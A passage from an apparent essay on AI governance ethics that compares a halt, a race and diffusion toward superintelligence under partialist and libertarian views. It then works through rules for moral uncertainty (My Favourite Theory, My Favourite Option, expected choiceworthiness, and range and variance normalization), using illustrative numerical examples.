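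The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer rejects this loyalty. He finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were so, he says, we should side with what is right rather than with our tribe. Grau thinks the dispute reflects different moral sensibilities and may never end. He doesn't try to say how much being human should count. This leaves a planner with little guidance, because a loyalty that only breaks ties may rank the plans differently from one that outweighs billions of good lives.

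One participant in the 2025 debate also objected that valuing the species above its members is like valuing a nation's survival above its citizens' welfare. They imagined a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys a century of utopia and dies peacefully, and then sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone alive has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans take their place. Most people would probably choose the utopia. That would show that loyalty to the species has limits, but not that it is weak, since the alternative is so awful for everyone alive.

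A partialist planner puts the halt first. If she fears a sudden takeover by a badly designed system, she ranks the race last, because it gives competitors the most reason to hurry. If she worries more that AI systems will slowly outcompete people for jobs and resources, diffusion may be worse than the race.

Her ranking could also change if AI successors might count as human. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu imagines finding out that half the population is made of silicon rather than carbon. He thinks we wouldn't be much bothered, and concludes that species can't really matter to us. Grau answers that we would still regard these people as human, because we care about the everyday concept of a human rather than the biologist's. Someone who would extend the everyday concept to digital minds that grew out of human lives has less reason to want a halt.

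### Rights against coercion

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that "there are things no person or group may do" to individuals (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*). He treated rights as side-constraints, meaning that a planner can't simply trade them off against lives saved.

An enforced halt appears to violate libertarian rights on a large scale. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar for the United States, would bar any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligence. MIRI's rules on chip clusters would also limit property rights. Both would use force against people who haven't harmed anyone yet.

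Most libertarian and free-market writers on AI policy oppose bans for reasons like this. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (Castro, 2025) says that a ban would break with America's tradition of protecting the freedom to think and innovate. *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026) calls a pause the wrong solution, and *The AI Future* (Frazier, 2026) favors "rights-respecting, iterative governance". Londoño and Frazier are both at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. None of the three writers opposes all AI policy. Castro, for instance, supports strong oversight, including incident monitoring and audits.

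A state-led race raises the same worry about government power, because libertarians fear that a government will use AI against its own citizens. Weissmueller (2026), in *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, warns that surveillance tools meant for foreign enemies could be used this way. Libertarians can more easily accept a race between private companies, with little government control, than a government project that takes over laboratories and keeps its work secret.

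Diffusion needs the least coercion. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a blog post, proposes competing private certifiers, voluntary standards and personal "Guardian" AIs that protect their users from manipulation. These might work well against fraud or faulty products, because customers can leave a company that lets them down, but they are much less useful if the first serious failure kills everyone.

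The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" and suggests that AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new kinds of society possible. The idea intrigues him as a classical liberal and frightens him as a conservative.

This version of libertarianism ranks diffusion first and the halt last, unless the government that wins the race would probably keep its new power over its own citizens, in which case the race comes last. The ranking also depends on how dangerous AI is. Castro calls today's AI systems "powerful tools, not autonomous threats", and says that proposals for a ban rest on speculation. If he is wrong about the danger, libertarians have to consider the rights of the people whom developers put at risk.

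### Rights against imposed risk

Nozick begins his discussion of risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by asking why we shouldn't let people violate each other's rights as long as they pay full compensation. One of his answers is fear. If a stranger told you he might break your arm next month, and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month on edge. Other people would be afraid that they were next, and nobody would compensate them. So a society may prohibit some acts even if the victims would be fully compensated.

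Risky acts are harder to judge, because most of them hurt nobody and it is unclear how small a chance of harm still violates someone's rights. Nozick considers setting a limit on expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. But natural-rights theorists say that stealing a penny violates rights, so the limit could be no higher than a penny. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone would reach that limit. Nozick thinks it is hard to see how the natural-rights tradition could draw a principled line.

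Nozick gives three ways to deal with a risky act. We can prohibit it, allow it if the person who takes the risk compensates anyone he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk. Compensation after the fact is a problem even for a single death, and Nozick suggests that people could, while alive, sell the right to any payment due on their death. This would not work for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or collect, so the remaining options are to prohibit the act or compensate everyone in advance.

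Nozick's principle of compensation says that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must compensate anyone the ban puts at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. If we stop an epileptic from driving, for example, we should help with the cost of taxis. But we owe nothing to a man we stop from playing Russian roulette on us, or to a manufacturer we stop from using a dangerous process when he has other ways to make money. An AI company that could still sell safer systems looks like the manufacturer, so by this reasoning governments could forbid it to build superintelligence without compensating it or violating its rights.

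In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that risking other people's property without being able to cover the loss is "an indirect form of probabilistic theft", and that a developer must pay the owners in advance if the loss would kill them. A commenter estimated the bill by valuing the world at 20 years of its economic output, leaving out the value of human life. If the risk of an AI apocalypse by 2100 is 0.38 per cent, developers would owe about $100 billion a year until then. At the illustrative 20 per cent risk used earlier, they would owe four years of the world's output in total.

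Other commenters doubted that such a scheme would be libertarian in practice. Lawmakers would have to decide how risky each activity was, and could use that discretion against anything they disliked. Some people would refuse any payment, so a rule that required everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Soares replied that he wasn't proposing a policy, only arguing that letting companies go ahead at the present level of knowledge is very wrong, even from a laissez-faire perspective.

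The economist Murray Rothbard thought that Nozick had already conceded too much. He wrote that once we may use force against people because their activities are risky, "the sky is the limit". Warren (2026) develops this objection in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*. He argues that we may use force only against aggression, such as an armed robber trying to enter your home, and not against acts that merely make aggression more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza.

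It is unclear whether a superintelligence project counts as aggression. Its developers don't intend to hurt anyone, so it is closer to drunk driving or a dangerous science experiment, and Warren admits that his notion of aggression doesn't clearly cover those. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether to make an exception for an imminent catastrophe, and Nozick mostly avoided the question. A libertarian can thus accept that superintelligence might kill everyone and still deny that the risk gives anyone the right to stop the project, though many people would see that as a reason to reject the theory.

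If people have a right against grave risks they haven't accepted, the halt ranks first. The race ranks last, because a few people would impose the danger on billions of foreigners who have no say. Diffusion is somewhat closer to an arrangement suggested by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which people accept ordinary risks from one another because each gains the freedom to impose such risks. But the same right would also count against diffusion if it gave careless developers the means to kill everyone.

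This ranking could change if either of two premises is false. The first is that people have not consented to the risk. If everyone knowingly accepted it in return for longer lives, the objection would disappear, but there is little sign that they do. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Even a majority in favour could not consent for the rest. The second premise is that governments can enforce a halt without doing something just as bad. Strikes on data centres would endanger people who never agreed to that risk, and might start a war.

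### First and last choices

Many people with these values would forbid some plans instead of giving them low scores. A libertarian may rule out a halt even if it would save more lives than diffusion, and someone loyal to humanity may refuse any plan that hands the world to AI. "Last choice" in the table can therefore mean "forbidden", which makes it harder to combine these views with others by adding up scores.

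| Version | First choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Partial to family and friends, some of them old or ill | Race or diffusion, whichever helps them sooner | Halt |
| Partial to a nation that can win safely | Race | Diffusion |
| Partial to a nation that the race endangers | Halt, by agreement | Race |
| Partial to humanity | Halt | Race |
| Libertarian, rights against coercion | Diffusion | Halt |
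| Libertarian, rights against imposed risk | Halt | Race |

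## Scoring each plan under each view, and the two simplest rules

A planner needs scores to see how close a view's second choice comes to its first, because a list of first and last choices doesn't include that information. She can calculate a plan's score under a view with Hedden's formula, multiplying each outcome's probability by its value on that view and adding up the results. She uses her own forecasts for every view, so only the values differ.

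### From forecasts to scores

Suppose only three outcomes are possible, with the following probabilities and values. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates.

| Outcome | Halt | Race | Diffusion | Longtermist value | Person-affecting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe superintelligence while most people now alive are still living | 0% | 70% | 47% | 100 | 100 |
| Safe superintelligence after most of them have died | 90% | 0% | 31% | 100 | 50 |
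| Extinction within their lifetimes | 10% | 30% | 22% | 0 | 0 |

The longtermist doesn't mind when superintelligence arrives, so the halt is worth 90, the race 70 and diffusion 47 + 31 = 78. On the person-affecting view, an ordinary lifespan is worth half as much as one that superintelligence extends, which is close to the ratio of 18 to 33 that a 3 per cent discount rate gave earlier. The halt is then worth 45, the race 70 and diffusion 47 + 15.5 = 62.5.

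The scores are easier to read if each view's worst plan gets 0 and its best gets 100. On the longtermist view, diffusion is 8 points above the race on a 20-point range, so it gets 40. On the person-affecting view, it is 17.5 points above the halt on a 25-point range, so it gets 70. This rescaling loses nothing within a view. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) explains that when a view measures distances between options, only the ratios of those distances are meaningful. Rescaling does not settle whether 100 points on one view matter as much as 100 on another.

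### The running example

The planner in this example has credence in four views, including a partialist view that favours her own nation and a libertarian view that objects to coercion.

| View | Credence | Halt | Race | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 0.40 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Person-affecting | 0.30 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Partialist (national) | 0.15 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Libertarian (anti-coercion) | 0.15 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

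The longtermist scores assume that the halt eventually ends and that it lowers the total risk of extinction to 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the race. If secret projects or a war over enforcement pushed that risk above 30 per cent, the halt would become the worst plan on this view.

The person-affecting scores assume that the halt outlasts most people now alive, that the race is the quickest route to longer lives, and that the winner shares the medicine. If the winner didn't share it, diffusion would probably rank first. Diffusion scores as high as 70 because it has a nearly even chance of bringing safe superintelligence in time.

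The partialist's scores also depend on which country is ahead. They assume that if the countries race, the planner's country has a 60 per cent chance of winning safely and its rival 10 per cent, and that diffusion leaves her country ahead 22 per cent of the time. They also assume that a safe future is worth 100 to her with the lead and 40 without it, and that extinction is worth 0. The halt is then worth 36, the race 64 and diffusion 44.4, which rescale to 0, 100 and 30. The halt comes last because it gives up the lead for certain, whereas the earlier ranking put diffusion last. For a planner who cares more about holding the rival back, the halt would score 30 and diffusion 0.

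The libertarian cares about how people carry out a plan as well as where it leads. The formula can handle this because an outcome may include the act itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out. The scores assume that coercion is certain under a halt, 60 per cent likely in a race and absent from diffusion. They leave out extinction, on the assumption that a developer who endangers people isn't coercing them. A libertarian who objects to imposed risk would reject that assumption.

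Bostrom's late pause is not in the table and joins the example later, with the moral parliament.

### Counting the same belief twice

A planner who doubts that states would keep a treaty should lower her estimate of the halt's chance of success, which lowers its expected value on every view on which results matter. The doubt gives her no reason to think that future people matter less. Suppose she also cuts her credence in the longtermist view from 0.40 to 0.30, because longtermists keep backing an unrealistic plan, and moves the difference to the person-affecting view. She has then counted her doubt twice and changed which view she considers most likely without learning anything about morality.

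She would make a similar mistake if she took each camp's forecasts along with its values, for example by using MIRI's view of the danger for the longtermist scores and an optimist's view for the person-affecting ones. The two rows would then differ partly because the forecasts differ, and her moral credences would determine how much weight each forecast gets, even though the danger from AI is a factual question. If she thinks the pessimists may be right, she should include that possibility in a single forecast and use that forecast in all four rows.

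### Views that only rank or only forbid

The formula depends on how much better one option is than another, and some moral views only rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues give Kant's ethics as a likely example. On this view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger.

We can sometimes find the distances by asking what a view implies about gambles. A score of 40 for diffusion means the longtermist considers it exactly as good as a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the halt and a 60 per cent chance of the race. This works if the view's judgements about gambles meet the consistency requirements of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Views that follow common sense closely often don't meet them. If a libertarian says only that diffusion is better than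 the race and the race is better than the halt, the race could get any score between 0 and 100. MacAskill and colleagues would handle such views with a voting rule that uses only the order of the options.

Views that forbid things are harder still to score, because almost any act has some chance of violating a prohibition. The Stanford entry discusses three ways to deal with this:

- Forbid an act only if its chance of a violation is above some limit, such as 0.1 per cent. This runs into Nozick's problem of where to draw the line, and two acts that are each below the limit may be above it together.
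- Compare plans first by their chance of a violation, and look at anything else only to break ties. A libertarian would then have to choose diffusion over the race even if the race were only slightly more likely to involve coercion and would save billions of lives.
- Put a ceiling on how much good results can count. If they can never add more than 100 points and a violation costs 1,000, nothing can justify a certain violation, but large enough benefits can justify a risk of up to 10 per cent.

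With the third method, the libertarian would always reject the halt, and would also reject the race if coercion were 60 per cent likely. The scores in the running example are less strict because they count coercion as a harm that enough good could outweigh.

### My Favourite Theory

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the view with the highest credence and ignore the others. In the running example, that is the longtermist view, at 0.40, so the planner chooses the halt. The rule is easy to apply and never requires her to compare values across views. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) says it also captures how many people already deal with moral uncertainty. They call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians, and try to act as their theory requires.

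However, the answer depends on how the planner counts theories. Longtermists disagree about the value of a future run by AI successors. Suppose she splits her 0.40 equally between a version of longtermism on which that future is worthless and one on which it is worth half as much as a future that people steer. Both versions favour the halt, but each has a credence of only 0.20. The person-affecting view, at 0.30, becomes the favourite and she chooses the race, even though she is as confident in longtermism as before. If she then splits the person-affecting view into two versions at 0.15 each, one that discounts later years and one that doesn't, she goes back to the halt.

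Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, count two theories as versions of the same theory only if the planner is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. This rule settles the matter, but awkwardly, because the two longtermist versions could easily disagree about some later choice, such as whether to let digital minds settle other stars. They therefore count separately, and the planner has to race.

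MacAskill and colleagues think this way of counting makes things worse, because a person may then have very little credence in her favourite theory. They imagine Tracy, who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 98 per cent in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so she has 1 per cent credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. Utilitarianism requires an option that is wrong under all 98 versions, but under My Favourite Theory she should still take it.

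Gustafsson replies that the objection depends on one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that is a different rule, with problems of its own. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there must be a better way to count theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. The second point is fair, but he doesn't say what the better way is, and a planner can't apply the rule until she has one.

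Christian Tarsney has proposed grouping theories whose values we can compare and following the group with the most credence. This would put the two longtermist versions back in one group. It might also add the person-affecting view to that group, since all three value the lives of people now alive. The planner would then have to weigh one view against the other, which My Favourite Theory was supposed to avoid.

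### My Favourite Option

Another rule, My Favourite Option, tells the planner to choose the plan that is most likely to be the best one. She adds up the credences of all the views that put each plan first:

- Halt: 0.40
- Race: 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45
- Diffusion: 0.15

She therefore chooses the race. Splitting longtermism makes no difference now, because both versions still count towards the halt. But if she moved only 0.03 of her credence from the partialist view to the longtermist one, the halt would win by 0.43 to 0.42.

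This rule has a counting problem too, but with options instead of theories. Suppose the planner distinguishes a race run by the government from one between private companies. The partialist may prefer the first because it keeps the technology at home, while the person-affecting view favours the second because it is faster. The race's 0.45 is then split into 0.15 and 0.30, so the halt wins with 0.40.

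The choice can also depend on whether a plan the planner has already rejected is still available. Suppose the great powers announce that they will never sign a treaty, which rules out the halt. The longtermist view prefers diffusion to the race, so diffusion now has a 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 chance of being the better of the two, and the planner should switch from the race to diffusion.

If we swap the partialist's scores for the halt and diffusion, as suggested above, My Favourite Option ranks the plans in a cycle when the planner compares them two at a time. The race beats the halt by 0.60 to 0.40, the halt beats diffusion by 0.55 to 0.45, and diffusion beats the race by 0.55 to 0.45. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how cycles like this can lead someone through a series of choices that leaves her certainly worse off than she needed to be. A planner who paid a little to change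 plans each time could end up with her original plan and less money.

### Ignoring the size of the stakes

Both rules use only each view's top-ranked plan. In the running example, if we raised diffusion's score to 99 on the three views that don't rank it first, it would be almost ideal on every view, but My Favourite Theory would still choose the halt and My Favourite Option would still choose the race.

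Newberry and Ord (2021) give an everyday example in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, and 30 per cent that the welfare of pigs matters too but that of clams is negligible. She has 10 per cent credence in a view that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in one that absolutely forbids eating pork. My Favourite Theory recommends the pie, and My Favourite Option recommends the clams, which are permissible on views with a total credence of 50 per cent. If only human welfare matters, choosing the curry just makes her dinner slightly less enjoyable, but if one of the other views is right, eating the pie or the clams could be a serious wrong. Ordering the curry therefore seems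 sensible, though neither rule recommends it.

The AI planner has a similar reason to care about stakes. On the forecasts above, choosing the race over the halt raises the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points. My Favourite Option would still pick the race if the increase were 60 points, as long as it still ranked first under the same views.

A defender of the simple rules can reply that we can't tell which view has more at stake, because moral theories don't come with a common scale for comparing stakes and any scale we choose may be arbitrary. Gustafsson still finds this reply convincing, but he has given up My Favourite Theory because of a case that doesn't require comparing stakes across theories.

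In a version of his case with simple numbers, a planner has a credence of 0.5 in each of two views. She knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between a bold plan, worth 5 on the view that gained and 1 on the other, and a moderate plan, worth 4 on both. Under both rules, she should choose the bold plan, whichever view gains.

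If the first view is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it. By that view's measure, always choosing the bold plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for always choosing the moderate plan. The calculation is the same if the second view is true. So the planner can know in advance that either rule will lead her to a worse policy, whichever view is right.

The stakes in this case oddly depend on which view the argument favours, but Gustafsson also constructs a more complicated case where they don't. He argues that any rule that avoids comparing values across views has the same fault, unless it lets options that are no longer available affect the choice.

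## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness on a common scale

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both ignore how far a view's second choice falls short of its first. Another rule uses that information. The planner multiplies each view's score for a plan by her credence in the view, adds up the results and chooses the plan with the highest total. Philosophers call this total the plan's expected choiceworthiness:

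EC(A) = Σᵢ cᵢ × CWᵢ(A).

Here cᵢ is her credence in view i, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of plan A on that view. The calculation has the same form as Hedden's formula for scoring a plan, with views in place of outcomes and credences in place of probabilities.

### The analogy with factual uncertainty

The rule's best-known defenders are MacAskill and Ord, who develop their argument in a book with Krister Bykvist. Expected utility theory tells people who are unsure about the facts to weigh each possible outcome by its probability. MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty calls for the same treatment, because how we should act under uncertainty doesn't normally depend on the subject. For example, we don't use a separate decision theory for biology.

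It makes sense to assign probabilities to basic moral claims. Critics may object to this because basic moral truths are necessary truths. But mathematical truths are necessary too, and someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if that digit is a 7.

People also can't always tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Sophie thinks it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person, and she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She may be unsure what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If factual and moral uncertainty called for different decision rules, she might have to find out which she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken. Someone choosing an AI transition plan could have the same problem. She may suspect that the lives of AI successors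 would be worth little, but not know whether she doubts that they would be conscious or that their kind of consciousness matters. It would be odd if her choice of plan depended on which doubt she had.

This argument supports treating factual and moral uncertainty alike more than it supports any particular rule. If it is rational to be especially wary of bad outcomes when the facts are uncertain, the planner should be equally wary of them when morality is uncertain. MacAskill and colleagues accept this.

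Some critics find the rule too demanding. A planner might feel, for instance, that a halt would require too great a sacrifice from people now alive, who would give up the chance of much longer lives. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this is a reason to have less credence in the moral view that requires the sacrifice. If the planner has already lowered her credence for that reason, she would count the same objection twice by also holding it against the rule.

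### The rule applied to the three plans

With the illustrative scores from the running example, the planner gets these totals:

| View and credence | Halt | Race | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist, 0.40 | 40 | 0 | 16 |
| Person-affecting, 0.30 | 0 | 30 | 21 |
| Partialist, 0.15 | 0 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Libertarian, 0.15 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 40 | 51 | 56.5 |

She chooses diffusion, although only the libertarian view, to which she gives a credence of 0.15, ranks it first. Diffusion has the highest expected score because no view ranks it last and the person-affecting view scores it at 70.

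Diffusion's lead is small, however. If its longtermist score were below 26.25 instead of 40, the race would win. A small change in the forecasts would also put the race ahead, because it alters several scores at once. If diffusion's extinction risk were 24 per cent instead of 22 per cent, and the probabilities of its safe outcomes all fell in proportion, its total would drop to about 50, just behind the race.

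The best plan also depends on the planner's credences. If she keeps her credences in the other three views in the same proportions, diffusion has the highest expected choiceworthiness when her credence in the longtermist view is between about 0.30 and 0.53. Below that range the race scores highest, and above it the halt does.

This comparison assumes that a point on one view is worth the same as a point on another. If a longtermist point is instead worth w points on the other views, the halt's total is 40w, diffusion's is 16w + 40.5, and the race's stays at 51. The halt has the highest total if w is above about 1.69, and the race does if w is below about 0.66.

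The planner can look for evidence about extinction risk and think harder about her credences. It is much less clear how she could find the value of w, because she can freely rescale any view's scores. Without some way to fix w, the rule gives no answer. Carr (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, likens adding up scores from incomparable theories to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

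### Values that two views share

One way to set a common unit is to find something both views value. Tarsney argues that some moral theories share principles strong enough to compare them precisely. MacAskill and colleagues think the comparison is obvious when two theories differ only about who counts. For example, a utilitarian who counts only existing people and one who counts everybody agree on how good it is to help an existing person, so the benefit to that person can serve as the unit.

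The longtermist and person-affecting views in the example can share a unit in this way. MacAskill and colleagues put the expected number of future people at tens of trillions or more. Suppose it is ten trillion, compared with eight billion people alive now, and that each future life is worth as much as an existing person's life after a timely and safe superintelligence. On the longtermist view, the 100 points between the race and the halt stand for 20 per cent of the future, or two trillion lives. On the person-affecting view, 100 points stand for a quarter of the possible benefit to existing people, or two billion lives. A longtermist point is then worth about 1,000 person-affecting points. If the other two views stay on the person-affecting scale, the halt wins easily. (Whether one view's stakes should be able to decide the choice like this is the subject of the next section.)

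The partialist and libertarian views may not fit on that scale. The planner could first combine the longtermist and person-affecting views, which share a unit, and then weigh the result against the others. The combined view would have a credence of 0.70, but its scores would be almost exactly the longtermist ones, so on a 0 to 100 scale the halt would get 70, diffusion 47.5 and the race 21. The planner's 0.30 credence in the person-affecting view would then count toward the plan that this view ranks last. MacAskill and colleagues reject this kind of stepwise procedure because lowering the planner's credence in a view can lead to a better result by that view's standards.

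Shared values don't always give a consistent unit either. Suppose one view values every extra year of life equally, while another gives priority to people who have lived fewer years by valuing a life at the square root of its length. On both views, saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one. If we save a 16-year-old who will then live nine more years, the gain is 9 on the first view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the second, so one unit on the second view equals nine on the first. For a 64-year-old with nine more years, the gain on the second view is only about 0.54, so one unit equals about 17, and the exchange rate therefore depends on whose life we use to set it.

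A third view can sometimes make two views comparable even when they have nothing in common. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who isn't sure whether only pleasure matters, only achievement matters, or both do, but is sure how to weigh them if both matter. It seems reasonable for him to use the same exchange rate to compare the pleasure-only and achievement-only views. An AI planner could compare the libertarian and person-affecting views this way if she knew how many lives would justify a given amount of coercion if both liberty and lives mattered. But MacAskill and colleagues also describe Beth, who is sure that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable even if both mattered. A planner who thinks the same about liberty and lives can't use this method.

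### Range and variance normalization

Where views have nothing in common, the planner can still put them on a common scale based on how spread out their scores are, which is called normalization. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every view and the worst as equally bad. His method, range normalization, gives the 0 to 100 scale the example has used so far. Lockhart compared it to giving every voter one vote, however strongly they feel.

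Critics replied that the choice of range is arbitrary, since we could just as well equalize the distance from the average option to the best one, or from the worst to the average. The range also depends only on the two extremes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Sophie is almost certain of a form of utilitarianism on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She also has a 0.000001 per cent credence in a view on which every act is either permitted or forbidden, and lying is forbidden. If we equalize the ranges across all possible decisions, a single lie is as bad on the second view as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

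In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose giving every view's scores the same variance instead. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. To normalize a view, the planner subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The longtermist view has a mean of 46.7 and a standard deviation of 41.1, so the halt, which scores 100, gets (100 − 46.7) / 41.1 = 1.30. The last row of the table gives the credence-weighted sum of the normalized scores.

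| View | Standard deviation | Halt | Race | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 41.1 | 1.30 | −1.14 | −0.16 |
| Person-affecting | 41.9 | −1.35 | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| Partialist | 41.9 | −1.03 | 1.35 | −0.32 |
| Libertarian | 41.1 | −1.14 | −0.16 | 1.30 |
| Weighted total | | −0.21 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The plans rank in the same order as before, with diffusion first. This is weak evidence for diffusion, because the two methods can't differ much with only three plans. On a 0 to 100 scale, the standard deviation of a view's scores ranges from 40.8, if the middle plan scores 50, to 47.1, if it ties with the best or the worst. Switching from range to variance therefore can't change the relative weight of two views by more than about 15 per cent, but the halt would win only if the longtermist view's relative weight rose by 69 per cent. With more plans, the methods can differ more, and adding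 a plan can itself change the normalized scores.

### Does variance normalization give every view an equal say?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend variance as the measure that gives equally credible views equal influence. They offer two arguments.

The first starts from the fact that a uniform view, one that gives every plan the same score, has no influence on the choice. We can plot any view as a point, with one axis for each plan, and measure its influence by its distance from the nearest uniform view. The longtermist view lies at (100, 0, 40) and its nearest uniform view at (46.7, 46.7, 46.7), so the distance is about 71. For a given number of plans, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the view's scores, so views with equal variance have equal influence by this measure.

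That result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we instead use the largest gap on any one axis, the same argument supports range normalization. If we add up the gaps on all axes, it supports a third method, based on the average distance from the median score.

The second argument is based on voting power. Suppose the planner doesn't yet know how she will divide her credence among the views, and then adds a tiny amount to one of them. This might change her decision, and the view's own scores measure how much better the new decision would be. Variance normalization is the only method that makes the expected improvement the same for every view. If we count only the chance of changing the decision and ignore the size of the improvement, the argument instead favors a method that equalizes the average gap between two options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance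 because it is the only measure that both arguments can support.

It also matters which options the planner includes. The table uses only the three plans, and MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour this narrow approach because people can actually carry it out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalize across all the decisions a planner might face, so that some decisions can matter more on one view than on another. (MacAskill and Ord helped to write both works, which appeared in the same year.)

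This disagreement could determine which AI plan is chosen. A longtermist may see the AI transition as one of the most important choices anyone will ever make, while a libertarian sees coercion at stake in ordinary decisions about taxes and policing. Normalizing across all decisions would then give the longtermist view more weight in the choice of AI plan, possibly enough for the halt to win. But nobody knows how to list every decision a planner might face, or how likely each one is.

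The narrow approach has a worse problem when only two plans are available. Each view's better plan gets 1 and its worse plan gets −1, however large the original gap between them, so the planner chooses the plan favored by the views with more total credence. Gustafsson argues that variance normalization has the same fault he found in My Favourite Theory. In his case of the bold and moderate plans, the bold plan loses more on one view than it gains on the other, but normalization removes that difference, so the planner keeps choosing the bold plan.

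### When more really is at stake on one view

Andrew Sepielli objects to giving each theory an equal say. He argues that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if less is at stake on one view, the planner's numbers should reflect that. MacAskill and colleagues agree, and they use variance normalization only where there is no fact about how two views compare.

They illustrate the problem with two utilitarian views. One counts only humans, and the other also counts each animal as half a human. A world with 100 humans is worth 100 on both views. Adding 800 animals leaves it at 100 on the first view and raises it to 500 on the second. If the options are these two worlds and an empty one, range normalization shrinks the 500 to 100, so the humans are worth only 20 on the second view. But someone who starts to care about animals doesn't usually conclude that people matter less than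 she thought. Similarly, a planner who starts to count future people would more naturally decide that extinction is worse than she had realized, not that the people around her matter less.

The longtermist view would then dominate the calculation, but that is no reason to assume that less is at stake on that view. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. This possibility could have dominated any calculation about the test, but that was no reason to think that destroying the planet would be less bad.

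The case against an equal say is therefore strong for the longtermist and person-affecting views, which overlap so much. It is weaker for the longtermist and libertarian views, unless the planner has an exchange rate between lives and liberty. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention limiting the influence of high-stakes views as another possible reason to normalize, even where the true comparison is known. Normalizing for this reason would depart from expected choiceworthiness and needs a separate defence.

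Two moral views can rank every option the same way but differ in how much is at stake. Suppose a planner who gave compatriots more weight than foreigners decides that both count equally. She may raise foreigners to the weight she gave compatriots, or lower compatriots to the weight she gave foreigners. Both resulting views rank all plans the same way, but more is at stake on the first. MacAskill and colleagues call the first view an amplified version of the second. They suggest that the strength of moral reasons may be a real quantity to which theories can assign different values, much as two theories of physics can assign different masses to the same object.

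If so, the planner can spread her credence over several values of w without knowing it exactly. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that a longtermist point is worth one point on the other views and 10 per cent confident that it is worth ten. The average is 1.9, so the halt wins. But if she keeps the longtermist unit fixed instead, a point on the other views is worth either 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.91. Diffusion then wins by about 53 to 40. Which unit she should keep fixed depends on whether she suspects that the long-run future matters more than she thought or that everything else matters less.

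### Views without exact scores

Carr calls finding a common unit the "easy problem" and is optimistic about solving it. The harder problem is that some views don't supply exact scores. Carr doubts that a credible theory could only rank options. Such a theory would put giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, without implying that the gap between donating and bombing is larger than the gap between the two donations. More plausibly, a theory implies that some gaps are much larger than others but doesn't determine their exact sizes.

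We can represent such a theory by a set of possible scores. Suppose the libertarian score for the race could be anything from 0 to 80, instead of exactly 40, and the person-affecting score for diffusion anything from 60 to 80, instead of exactly 70. These ranges don't express the planner's ignorance, because there are no exact scores for her to discover. One widely accepted rule for such cases permits any option that is best on at least one way of making the scores exact. To apply it, she has to know which exact scores go together. The totals at the ends of the ranges are:

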